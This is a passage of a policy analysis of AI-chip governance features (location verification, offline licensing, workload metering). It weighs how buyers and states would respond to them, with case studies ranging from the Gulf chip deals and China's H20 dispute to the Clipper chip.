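A diverter with a permanent business has more to fear from location verification. If the issuer doesn't check where the chips are, the diverter could keep a front company in Malaysia that applies for licence renewals by email and forwards the licences to the customer in China. With location verification, a single reply from a chip in Shenzhen could end the diverter's supply of new chips. If it planned to divert 1,000 chips a year for three years and was discovered after the first batch, it would lose 2,000 later sales, or $40 million in profit. That is $40,000 for each chip in the first batch, twice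 the figure in the table.

Combining the two features closes both gaps. The IAPS report *Location Verification for AI Chips* lists avoiding detection and avoiding remote shutdown among the reasons someone might fake a chip's location, and a diverter facing both features would have both reasons.

The $3,000 figure for metering is based on the assumption that the customer in China wants a discount for a chip that records its work. If the meter has to send its reports over the internet, the connection may reveal where the chip is, and the figure rises towards $20,000.

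A regulator should want these features to be a heavy burden on buyers who divert chips. Averaging that burden with other buyers' would make location verification look more strongly resisted than metering, even though nearly all the resistance to it comes from the people it is meant to catch.

### Foreign states

Price and paperwork matter less to a state than to a company. CSIS's *Trusted Chips*, a paper on semiconductor security in general, says that government agencies and defence contractors are very willing to bear compliance costs, while ordinary customers may not pay a premium. A state has more reason to worry about depending on another government.

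The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described two forms of that dependence in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). A government with authority over the hub of a network can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

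European governments reacted differently to these two uses of power. They objected when the Treasury's programme became public in 2006, but the European Union eventually negotiated conditions under which the surveillance could continue. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 and SWIFT again suspended Iranian banks, France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up their own channel for trade with Iran. It handled very little trade and closed in 2023. States may therefore negotiate over surveillance but seek an alternative when they fear being cut off. Two episodes in one network are weak evidence, though, and the European channel's failure shows that a state may not find a workable alternative.

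Location checks and meters on chips let an outsider watch the buyer, while licences let the issuer cut the buyer off. A state can limit what an outsider sees by keeping sensitive work on other machines. It can't protect itself from a licence refusal this way if all its good chips need licences, and a refusal could stop work at a tax office, a university and a weather service in the same week. This is why the table gives $6,000 for licensing and $2,000 for metering.

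Tracking and remote disabling aren't completely separate concerns, because someone who knows where a state's chips are can also choose more precisely which ones to cut off. Chinese regulators raised both when they questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip in 2025, according to CSIS.

Some states would rank the features differently. A close ally that sees almost no chance of a refusal may worry more about metering, especially on computers that simulate weapons. Secret sites also raise the cost of location verification. The table's average of $500 could arise, for example, if disclosing a chip's location cost about $9,000 for the one chip in 20 at a secret site and $50 for each of the others. Exempting the secret sites would then make the state's aversion nearly as low as an enterprise's.

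### What the Gulf buyers accepted

The best test of what state-backed buyers will accept comes from recent American chip sales to the Gulf. On 19 November 2025, the United States approved sales to G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to keep checking compliance, but its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not list the requirements. They were apparently still not public in January 2026, since a Middle East Institute memo from that month, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), raised the idea of publicising them.

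In February 2026, G42 announced a system meant to ease American fears that chips in the Gulf would give China a back door to the technology, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). The company planned to build monitoring, location verification and cryptographic tracking into its data centres, which The Circuit reports would offer "continuous visibility" into how the chips are used. MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Announces Assurance Framework To Secure Advanced US AI Chips* adds that the system would help show that all AI workloads on G42's machines were authorised. The system therefore goes well beyond location verification and resembles workload metering.

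G42 runs the chips in what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment, where it restricts access, screens staff, keeps continuous logs and separates the controlled machines from others. After a meeting in March 2026, the US State Department described this environment as already operational, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). That spring, G42 and its American partners were still exploring the broader system for showing how the chips are used. It is also unclear how much of the logs American officials can see for themselves. G42 has clearly accepted observation in principle, and some of it in practice. Much less is public about Humain, beyond the reporting conditions attached to its approval.

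Both companies also accepted a form of denial, though not the kind offline licensing would bring. In July 2026 the United States let G42 and Core42 buy advanced chips without an export licence. Under the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the two companies must apply to keep that status if they have not become American by 6 April 2027. The status expires automatically on that date unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The deadline doesn't apply to the Emirati government's own agencies, which can also buy without a licence. Humain has a narrower permission that Washington can revoke, and June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that it "may be ephemeral".

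These terms let Washington stop the supply of new chips, but the published terms don't mention a way to stop chips that G42 and Humain have already installed. If G42 loses its status in April, its existing machines should keep running, whereas chips on weekly operating licences could all be idle by mid-month. The Gulf deals are therefore evidence that these buyers will accept observation and an uncertain supply, but not that a state would accept offline licensing.

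The buyers may have strongly disliked the features and still accepted the deals, because neither company had a comparable alternative. No rival chip matches Nvidia's Blackwell for training, according to EnterpriseAM, and chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approval. G42 had also divested from Huawei. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, says the region has placed "a huge bet on Nvidia". If a Blackwell chip were worth $30,000 more to G42 than its best alternative, G42 would accept features that cost it $29,000. The chips were also part of a larger political bargain. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* presents the U.A.E.'s wider access to chips as a reward for Emirati military help, which makes it even harder to estimate what G42 would have paid to avoid the monitoring.

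The April deadline could force G42 to choose between protecting its access to chips and protecting its customers from American scrutiny. G42 sells "sovereign AI", computing that governments in the Middle East and Africa can use while keeping legal control of their data. American investigators with a warrant can obtain data that an American company holds anywhere in the world, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told the outlet that becoming American would "fatally compromise" G42's pitch. Yet Hindustan Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a mostly American-owned company. Park thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep G42's current status without restructuring. If G42 does become American, it will have accepted more exposure and given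 up much of its control to make its chip supply safer. That would be the clearest evidence so far that a state-backed buyer worries more about being denied chips than about being monitored.

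## Whether buyers believe a limited feature will stay limited

The drawbacks described so far assume that a chip sold with a location check will only ever check location. A buyer may doubt this, because the maker can replace the chip's firmware and its government may later require it to add more. A buyer who expects licensing or metering to follow will weigh some of their drawbacks when considering a chip that has neither. If a buyer's doubt is strong enough, it will treat all three features as backdoors, or unwanted ways into its machines, and ranking them will be pointless.

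### The argument step by step

1. To prove where it is, a chip needs its own private key, firmware whose state it can attest, and a way for the maker to update that firmware.
2. With the same parts and new firmware, the maker could add a licence check or a meter.
3. The US government could order the maker to do so, or the maker could decide to do it for its own reasons.
4. The buyer could not refuse the update, or would not notice it.
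5. A sensible buyer therefore counts part of the cost of licensing and metering when it decides whether to accept a location check.

Step 2 is sound because Petrie designed his licence as a firmware update, and the H100 already counts its own operations. A smuggler could defeat a firmware licence by physically tampering with the chip, but the licence would still restrict an honest buyer such as a hospital.

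Some supporters of location checks make step 2 easier to believe. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reassures critics that a location check needs only a software update, not a hardware change. This is a good response to concerns about cost, but it gives buyers little reason to trust that the feature will stay limited, because a maker that can add one function to installed chips can add another.

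Step 4 depends on the buyer. The owner of an isolated site can decline updates unless the chip blocks old firmware, a design CNAS has proposed. Most other owners need updates to fix security flaws, so declining them becomes riskier every year.

The argument's weakest link is between steps 1 and 5. Nvidia builds keys and signed firmware into its data-centre chips anyway, so a buyer who chooses an H100 without the location check still owns a chip to which Nvidia could add a licence. The argument is therefore mostly a reason to distrust American chips in general. It counts against location verification only if accepting the check makes later additions more likely. Accepting it might do so, because the servers, staff and reporting duties would already exist.

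### Three complaints in one word

People who call a feature a "backdoor" may mean that it is itself a vulnerability, that somebody will extend it, or that it shows a foreign government is in control. A remedy for one of these complaints may not address the others.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington non-profit that opposes the Chip Security Act, argues that location verification could make chips vulnerable to attack. The same chips would be sold in the United States, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where American military and government chips are, or disrupt them. Older chips would keep the flaw even after the rules changed. The worry about leaks is fair, but the danger of disruption depends on what the location software has permission to do. An attacker could do much more with firmware that can halt the chip than with a program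 that can only sign a number. The vulnerability complaint is therefore much stronger against licensing than against location checks.

Buyers fear function creep, in which a feature introduced for one purpose is later used for others. Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, gives the example of police who adopt facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. Flawless code would not prevent this, because the people extending the feature are the ones who legitimately control it.

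Vipra also objects to foreign control. All the most advanced AI chips depend on American technology at some point, so the United States could impose these features on the whole world by itself. Other countries could not verify whether it had kept unmonitored chips for itself. A ministry might object on these grounds even if the software were secure and Congress never added anything to it. The formula for C leaves out the political burden on the minister who has to defend the purchase in parliament.

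### The H20 affair

Nobody has shown that Nvidia's H20 had an embedded security feature, but CSIS calls the dispute over the chip an early example of the backlash such features can provoke.

Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip for China, to stay within American export limits. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Between those dates, Foster told Reuters about his plan for chips that would not boot without a licence, and said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, on 31 May, Foster (2025) presented location-proving circuits and time-limited licences as parts of one plan against smuggling, so an official in Beijing had little reason to treat them as separate ideas.

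On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues". *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's statement, which said American AI experts had revealed that the chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". The regulator did not name the experts or publish technical evidence. The most likely source of the claim is the American debate about the proposals. If so, the regulator turned a claim that Nvidia could build these features from existing parts into a claim that it already had.

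Nvidia answered within a week with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that its GPUs had kill switches or backdoors and said they should not have them. The second claim was aimed at policymakers in Washington, some of whom, as Nvidia noted, were proposing such features. Nvidia compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also distinguished hardware controls beyond the owner's reach from optional software that the owner controls, a distinction that supporters of location checks have quoted ever since. The denial proves little, because a maker would deny a hidden switch whether or not it existed. The lack of any public demonstration of such a switch is stronger evidence that there isn't one.

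Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work, Bloomberg reported on 12 August 2025. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, after officials concluded that domestic chips had caught up with what Nvidia could sell in China. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter to October. American restrictions caused part of the fall, but Washington had licensed some buyers by the autumn, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said large orders never came because of geopolitics and Chinese competition.

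The H200, a much more powerful chip, had a similar reception in 2026. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to its sale to China, and the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January. The conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* include independent testing in the United States and customer screening, but no location check. By 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

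Small deliveries followed, and by mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). China was licensing imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that the US allowance for each company was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation. On 17 November Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

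About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong by then, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which at $30,000 per chip equals 80,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the 600,000 as sales, or one of the numbers is wrong.

### What Chinese companies wanted

Chinese companies paid more for Nvidia's chips, although they should have demanded a discount if they had believed their regulator. In *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*, Sen relays a report that a server with eight H200s sold for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by late October 2026, roughly triple the price a year earlier. That is about $112,000 per chip, including its share of the server. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion.

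Scarcity drove the price up, so the price does not show how much buyers feared a hidden switch. A company could have cut its offer by $5,000 per chip because of that fear and still paid $112,000. But these buyers clearly valued the chips far more than they feared a switch.

Beijing had other reasons to keep the chips out. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, it restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even as Chinese companies needed more computing power. The reported reason for stopping purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D was the quality of domestic chips, not a backdoor. If officials had been sure that Washington could shut down H200s, they probably would not have let two of the country's most important technology companies install 10,000 each.

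Security and industrial policy overlap. A government that fears losing access to foreign chips has a good reason to build a domestic industry, and capping imports limits the damage if someone switches the foreign chips off. The guidance against using H20s for government work is the best evidence of real aversion, because the state is effectively the customer in that case. The pressure on private companies is weak evidence of what those companies would have chosen themselves.

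The affair shows that proposals alone can give a rival government grounds for an accusation, but it is poor evidence of how many sales chipmakers would lose from a real location check. China had its own chip industry to promote and could have made the accusation regardless of what Congress did. Malaysia and Brazil have no comparable industry to protect, so their governments have less reason to repeat the accusation.

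### Clipper and the Pentium III

American technology companies have twice before faced a public backlash over a chip feature. The Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993, gave officials access to the content of phone calls. Intel's processor serial number, introduced in 1999, identified only the machine.

The Clipper chip encrypted phone calls but gave the government a way to decrypt them. Two federal agencies each held half of the key for every chip. At the start of a call, the phone sent the key for that call, encrypted so that only someone with both halves of the chip's key could recover it. Police with legal authority could request the halves and listen. The government promised buyers that access would be strictly limited, but the limit depended on officials following the procedure.

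Few buyers accepted the Clipper chip. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed it. Only one commercial phone ever included it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, and the government abandoned the plan.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also found a design flaw that let users bypass the backdoor. The Center mistakenly describes the flaw as a route for unauthorised access through the backdoor. The receiving phone checked the block of data with only a 16-bit checksum, so a user could try about 65,000 fake blocks and expect to find one that passed. The call would then go through, strongly encrypted, and the police could not decrypt it. A determined criminal could have evaded the backdoor this way, but ordinary customers who used the phone as intended would still have been exposed to it.

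Clipper is a weak precedent for location verification. The key used to verify location signs a reply to a timed signal and does not decrypt a customer's data. Clipper's buyers also wanted privacy above all, which the backdoor weakened, and they could use other encryption without it. Most buyers of AI chips want computing power, which a location check does not reduce, and they have fewer substitutes. Clipper is more like a detailed workload meter, because both require buyers to trust officials to look at their information only when the rules allow.

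Intel's serial number is a harder case for anyone who thinks a minimal feature is safe. In January 1999 Intel announced that every Pentium III would have a unique number that software could read. Intel wanted it to make online shopping safer and help companies keep track of their computers. Privacy groups called for a boycott within days, because websites could use the number to track a person across sites. Intel then promised to ship the chip with the number switched off, and gave owners a program to control it. In February the German magazine *c't* reported that other software could switch the number back on without the owner's knowledge. Intel left the number out of its next main processor, the Pentium 4.

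A feature that discloses only identity can therefore still fail, and an off switch does not reassure buyers if someone else can turn the feature back on. Intel gave in to complaints about its processor serial number, but its customers did not leave. Its revenue rose by 12% in 1999 to a record $29.4 billion. Many customers had probably never heard of the number, and several PC makers disabled it before sale.

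The comparison is weak on anonymity, because someone browsing the web at home may not want strangers to recognise the machine, whereas a data-centre operator buys its chips by contract under its own name. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips have unique keys and have not provoked a similar boycott. Hardware identifiers have also returned to home computers. Since 2021 Windows 11 has required a security module that holds a unique key and also protects the owner's encrypted disk. Buyers seem to tolerate an identifier better when it is useful to them.

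### What the safeguards prevent

Supporters of location checks offer several assurances that the feature will stay small. Each one rules out a particular kind of abuse.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| The kill-switch clause in the Chip Security Act | Officials treating the Act as an order to build kill switches | A later law, or a chipmaker's own decision |
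| Open designs | Hidden functions in the published version | Different code on the machine, or a later version |
| Outside audits | Functions that the maker conceals from the public | Changes after the audit |
| Customer-controlled software | Updates the customer has not agreed to | A supplier that sells only to customers who agree |

Under the clause that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes, the Act does not require a kill switch, but a chipmaker remains free to add one. The clause bars anyone from construing the Act as requiring "any chip security mechanisms that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would make a chip stop outside a permitted area. The Action Fund goes further and says that the Act forbids kill switches. CSIS also read the draft as a stronger prohibition than this wording. Even if the Act did forbid kill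 switches, Congress could later change it.

The same bill would also have the Commerce and Defense Departments assess further mechanisms once location checks are in place. CSIS says these could include slowing chips down and could become compulsory within two years. Section 4(b) of the Senate version, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law quotes, orders a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The two provisions can stand together in law because a study is not a requirement, but a foreign ministry reading both would still be right to doubt that American legislators had settled on location checks alone.

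Open designs and audits work best together. Customers can read the source code of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program, but they also need a way to check that the published code matches what is running. An audit would help with the chip's firmware, which remains closed. But the buyer and seller would need to agree on the auditor, and China would be unlikely to accept one that the US government had picked.

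Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is probably the clearest case so far of a chip feature outgrowing its original limits. Less than a year after presenting it as opt-in software, Nvidia announced that overseas neoclouds would have to run it for government audits, though no law required Nvidia to do this. These operators can still read the code, but they can no longer decline the software without putting their supply at risk. The change widened who must use the software and who may see the results, but did not turn it into a licence or a workload meter for the government. Nothing suggests that the software has gained the power to stop a chip.

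Foster's planned bill to license the operation of advanced chips will be a more direct test. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already includes the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), so Congress could require location checks this winter and debate operating licences a few months later. The first measure may build support for the second, because supporters of Foster's bill could cite any smuggled cluster that officials located but could not switch off.

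Buyers should first check whether his bill covers chips already sold. If it applies only to new chips, a company that accepted a location check in 2026 can keep using its chips on the terms it agreed to and decide again at its next purchase. If the bill adds licences to installed chips through an update, buyers would have good reason to doubt any later promise that a feature will stay limited.

### The price of distrust

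The foreign state's invented costs, $500 per chip for location verification, $6,000 for licensing and $2,000 for metering, show how much this doubt could matter. Let q be the probability, in the state's view, that accepting a location check will lead to both of the others. Location verification then costs it

C = $500 + q × ($6,000 + $2,000) = $500 + $8,000q.

The $6,000 already includes the chance that the issuer would refuse a renewal, so q is only the probability that licensing is introduced. If the governed chip is worth $3,000 more to the state than its fallback, the state switches to the fallback when $500 + $8,000q exceeds $3,000, or when q is above 31.25%.

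| Probability of both additions (q) | Cost of accepting a location check | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500 | Buys |
| 10% | $1,300 | Buys |
| 25% | $2,500 | Buys |
| 50% | $4,500 | Leaves |
| 100% | $8,500 | Leaves |

When q is 10%, most of the cost of a location check comes from features that the chip doesn't have. Making the check itself less intrusive could save the state at most $500, while cutting q from 50% to 25% would save it $2,000.

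The threshold rises if the additions come late. If licensing and metering arrive three years into a chip's five-year life, and their costs are spread evenly, the state bears only two-fifths of the $8,000, or $3,200. It then stays unless q is above 78%. A believable promise to change nothing for three years would therefore be quite valuable, even from a government that could not promise more.

The decision also depends on what the state would buy instead. If the fallback is an older Nvidia chip, Nvidia could update that one as well. Suppose the state sees a 40% chance of additions on the governed chip and a 30% chance on the older one, with the same costs on both. Choosing the governed chip then adds only 10 percentage points of risk, or $1,300 in expected cost, so the state buys it even though q is 40%, above the 31% threshold. A Chinese chip carries no risk of American additions, so the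 original threshold applies if that is the fallback.

Distrust also affects the ranking of the features less than the objection suggests. Suppose the state thinks each feature has the same probability, q, of bringing the other two. At a q of 31.25%, location verification costs $3,000, metering about $4,030 and licensing about $6,780. The gaps narrow as q rises, but the order stays the same until they disappear at 100%. The order changes only if location verification seems more likely to expand than the alternatives. For example, a power meter outside the chip, which nobody could turn into a licence, would cost the state $2,000. The state would prefer it to a location check once the check's q passed about 19%.

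A seller who thought buyers were too suspicious could offer a warranty that paid $8,000 per chip if licensing and metering were later added. A buyer who put the probability of that, q, at 50% would then count only the $500, while a seller who put it at 5% would expect to pay $400 per chip. But an update would reach every chip at once, so a seller with a million chips under warranty would owe $8 billion in the same month. The law that imposed the new features could also cancel the warranty.

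## Whether a minimal feature set keeps low-risk buyers

A government that wants to keep hospitals, friendly states and AI developers on governed chips could ask for location verification and nothing else. The argument for stopping there has five premises:

1. A location check costs low-risk buyers little.
2. Even with the check, the governed chip is better than their fallback option.
3. They trust that the check will not grow into something worse.
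4. A location check does useful work without the other features.
5. If high-risk buyers leave, their departure does not defeat the purpose.

### The cost of the check

Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* calls timed location checks fully privacy-preserving. That claim is too strong for a secret military site but about right for a hospital.

The premise is less secure if the law allows more than timed signals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year, instead of 180 days, to impose the requirement and accepts periodic on-site audits as one way to meet it. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, reads the bill as letting the department choose the method. Dorsey says the exporting companies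 choose it.

That choice matters most to small buyers. Suppose the owner pays $10,000 per inspection, four times a year for five years. The total is $200,000, which is $20 per chip for a neocloud with 10,000 chips and $2,000 per chip for a hospital with 100. Exporters would probably choose the signal because it is cheaper for their customers. The Commerce Department could itself protect small buyers by waiving routine inspections for anyone whose chips answer the signal.

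### Two advantages, four sets of features

A buyer chooses the governed chip if its advantage over the fallback option (A) exceeds the total cost of its features (C). The table shows the total of the invented costs for each of the three lawful buyers, and whether each would choose the chip when A is $3,000 and when A is $1,000.

| Features | Enterprise | Foreign state | Frontier developer | Who stays if A is $3,000 | Who stays if A is $1,000 |
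|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | $50 | $500 | $50 | All three | All three |
| Location and licensing | $650 | $6,500 | $2,050 | Enterprise and developer | Enterprise |
| Location and metering | $1,550 | $2,500 | $5,050 | Enterprise and state | Nobody |
| All three features | $2,150 | $8,500 | $7,050 | Enterprise | Nobody |

When the chip has a $3,000 advantage over its rival, every buyer accepts location verification. Adding offline licensing loses the state, and adding workload metering as well loses the developer. If the advantage drops to $1,000, the developer leaves even without metering, so a government can lose as many buyers when a rival gets cheaper as when it requires another feature.

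These costs are invented, and different ones would change which buyers leave. Location verification should still leave a larger margin for error than the full set. It keeps all three buyers as long as the advantage is above $500, while the full set keeps them only if the advantage is above $8,500.

That margin matters because the fallback is improving, at least in China. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips there in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman. He opposes the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, and compares them with a 1998 measure he voted for, which put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those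 rules.

The satellite case is a warning about requiring buyers to get American permission, but it applies less to location checks, which don't require buyers to ask for anything. The Huawei figure also includes shipments inside China, where Beijing restricts imports of Nvidia's chips, so it is weak evidence of what a bank in Brazil could buy instead. Still, anyone designing a feature set to last five years should expect A to shrink.

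### How much doubt a buyer can afford

If the chip's advantage over the alternative is $3,000, the foreign state stops accepting a location check once the chance that licensing and metering will follow reaches about 31%. If the advantage is $1,000, it stops at just over 6%. The enterprise's threshold is about 45% even at $1,000, because the later features would cost it less. The third premise is therefore weakest for foreign states with a good alternative.

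Such a state can point to the Commerce Department's remote-access rule of November 2026. Under that rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the operator starts renting them to a Chinese company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Washington thus changed the terms for chips it had already allowed to be exported. The rule does not rely on any feature of the chip, and it applies whether or not the chip has a location check. Choosing an older Nvidia chip therefore would not protect a buyer who fears more rules like this one. The buyer would have to avoid American technology altogether, which few buyers outside China can currently do.

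### What a location check misses

A location check leaves a diverted chip running. The benefit comes afterwards, when Nvidia refuses the customer's next order or investigators trace the reseller.

The check also helps inspectors decide where to look, even if smugglers take their chips offline. Suppose smugglers have diverted 5,000 of a million exported chips and taken them offline, and another 20,000 have stopped responding for innocent reasons such as repairs. An inspector who picks from all million chips at random has a one in 200 chance of picking a diverted one. Picking only from the chips that have stopped responding raises the chance to one in five.

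A minimal feature set does not help against misuse of a chip that stays in its approved location. A cluster in Malaysia can pass every check while a local customer uses it to plan cyberattacks, or while a company in Beijing trains a model on it over the internet.

The November rule addresses the second of these cases by regulating cloud services. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places.

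The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in American export law. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would perform

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 365 × 86,400 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24

operations in a year, just under the 10^25 at which the EU's extra duties begin. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough for most ordinary business, or train a fairly large model slowly.

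A company can only partly avoid the limit by renting chips from several places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them. A company that rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators would seem to comply. It could use all 7,000 to answer users' requests, but would struggle to train one model on them.

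Enforcement depends on customer checks. Data centres must find out who owns their customers, and suppliers must keep records of those checks. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the matter before shipping. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

For this gap, a customer check is better than a workload meter, which can show that 5,000 chips are training a model but not that the customer's parent company is in Beijing. A customer check also puts the burden on neoclouds rather than on buyers such as a hospital that runs its own machines and has no tenants to check. A neocloud has to keep the records and share some customer information with its supplier, and it may well regard that information as a trade secret.

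The rule's ownership checks rely on paperwork, so a shell company could fool a data centre as easily as it fools a chip exporter. The rule may also be open to challenge in court. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, and had backed a bill that would have given it clearer authority. TechRadar reports that Nvidia supports legislation to give the rule a firmer legal basis.

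The rule also does not cover a lawful owner in a permitted country who trains something dangerous. To catch that, a government would need a workload meter or direct regulation of AI developers. The fourth premise therefore holds for catching smugglers but not for overseeing frontier training.

### Where high-risk buyers go

The fifth premise also depends on the purpose. If the United States wants to keep its chips out of China, a diverter who stops buying them serves that goal. But if it wants to watch for dangerous training runs, a developer who switches to ungoverned chips can still carry them out, and officials can no longer see them.

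Smugglers can turn to older chips that have no reliable location check, and millions of these are already in use. Older chips will get slower relative to new ones every year, but for the first few years a location check may affect which chips smugglers buy more than how many.

The more low-risk buyers accept an optional check, the more strongly a refusal suggests that a buyer is high-risk. Suppose ten of 100 buyers are high-risk and nine of those ten refuse. If 85 of the 90 low-risk buyers accept, only 14 buyers refuse in total, so inspectors can visit them all, and most of them are high-risk. If only 45 low-risk buyers accept, 54 buyers refuse, and just one in six of them is high-risk.

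Economic theory suggests that the first outcome might happen by itself, through a process economists call unravelling. The safest buyers accept observation to set themselves apart, which makes the remaining buyers look riskier. The next safest then accept for the same reason, and so on until only the riskiest still refuse.

### What happened when drivers could choose

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies a similar programme in car insurance. A large American insurer invited new customers to plug a tracking device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded measures such as speed, mileage, night driving and hard braking. Drivers got a discount for agreeing, and those with good scores paid less later. The study's data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

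Drivers became 30% safer on average while the device was in the car, but this change explained only 64% of the difference in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers. The scores also still predicted risk after the device was removed, so the drivers who volunteered must have been safer to begin with.

Jin and Vasserman estimated how much drivers disliked being monitored by modeling the choices of 283,000 customers in three Midwestern states, using data that included the prices competing insurers offered them. The average driver acted as if monitoring cost $93, about 15% of the average six-month premium of $632. Safer drivers minded monitoring less. Even so, few drivers signed up despite large discounts, and safer drivers did not keep leaving the unmonitored group until only the riskiest remained.

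The study of drivers suggests that low-risk chip buyers may accept observation more readily than high-risk ones. But many safe drivers also refused, so a buyer's refusal shouldn't be taken as a sign of guilt.

The $93 does not measure resistance to chip features. It includes the effort of driving more carefully and the bother of making another decision, as well as any loss of privacy. The device recorded how people drove, so it was more like a workload meter than a location check, and it was removed after six months, whereas a chip keeps its features for life. The data went to a private company that already knew a lot about its customers, not to a foreign government. Perhaps most importantly, safe drivers had something to gain, while a hospital that proves its chips are where they should be gets nothing for it unless somebody arranges a reward.

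### Ways to hold on to buyers

Export licensing could supply that reward. In October 2023 the Commerce Department asked for ideas on exempting chips whose hardware limited the training of large models, according to CNAS. When Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, made his proposal, a company in a partly restricted country could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. He suggested cutting this to 200 in countries with a high risk of diversion, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features. A location check that resisted tampering could have been enough for certification. A company in a high-risk country that wanted 1,000 chips would then have had a good reason to prefer certified ones, while one that wanted 50 could have bought either kind without a licence.

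Burga's lower limit alone might not have deterred smugglers much. If a shell company costs $3,000, the nine needed to import 1,700 chips in lots of 200 would cost $27,000, or about $16 per chip. Smugglers would have more trouble getting nine new companies past the exporters' checks.

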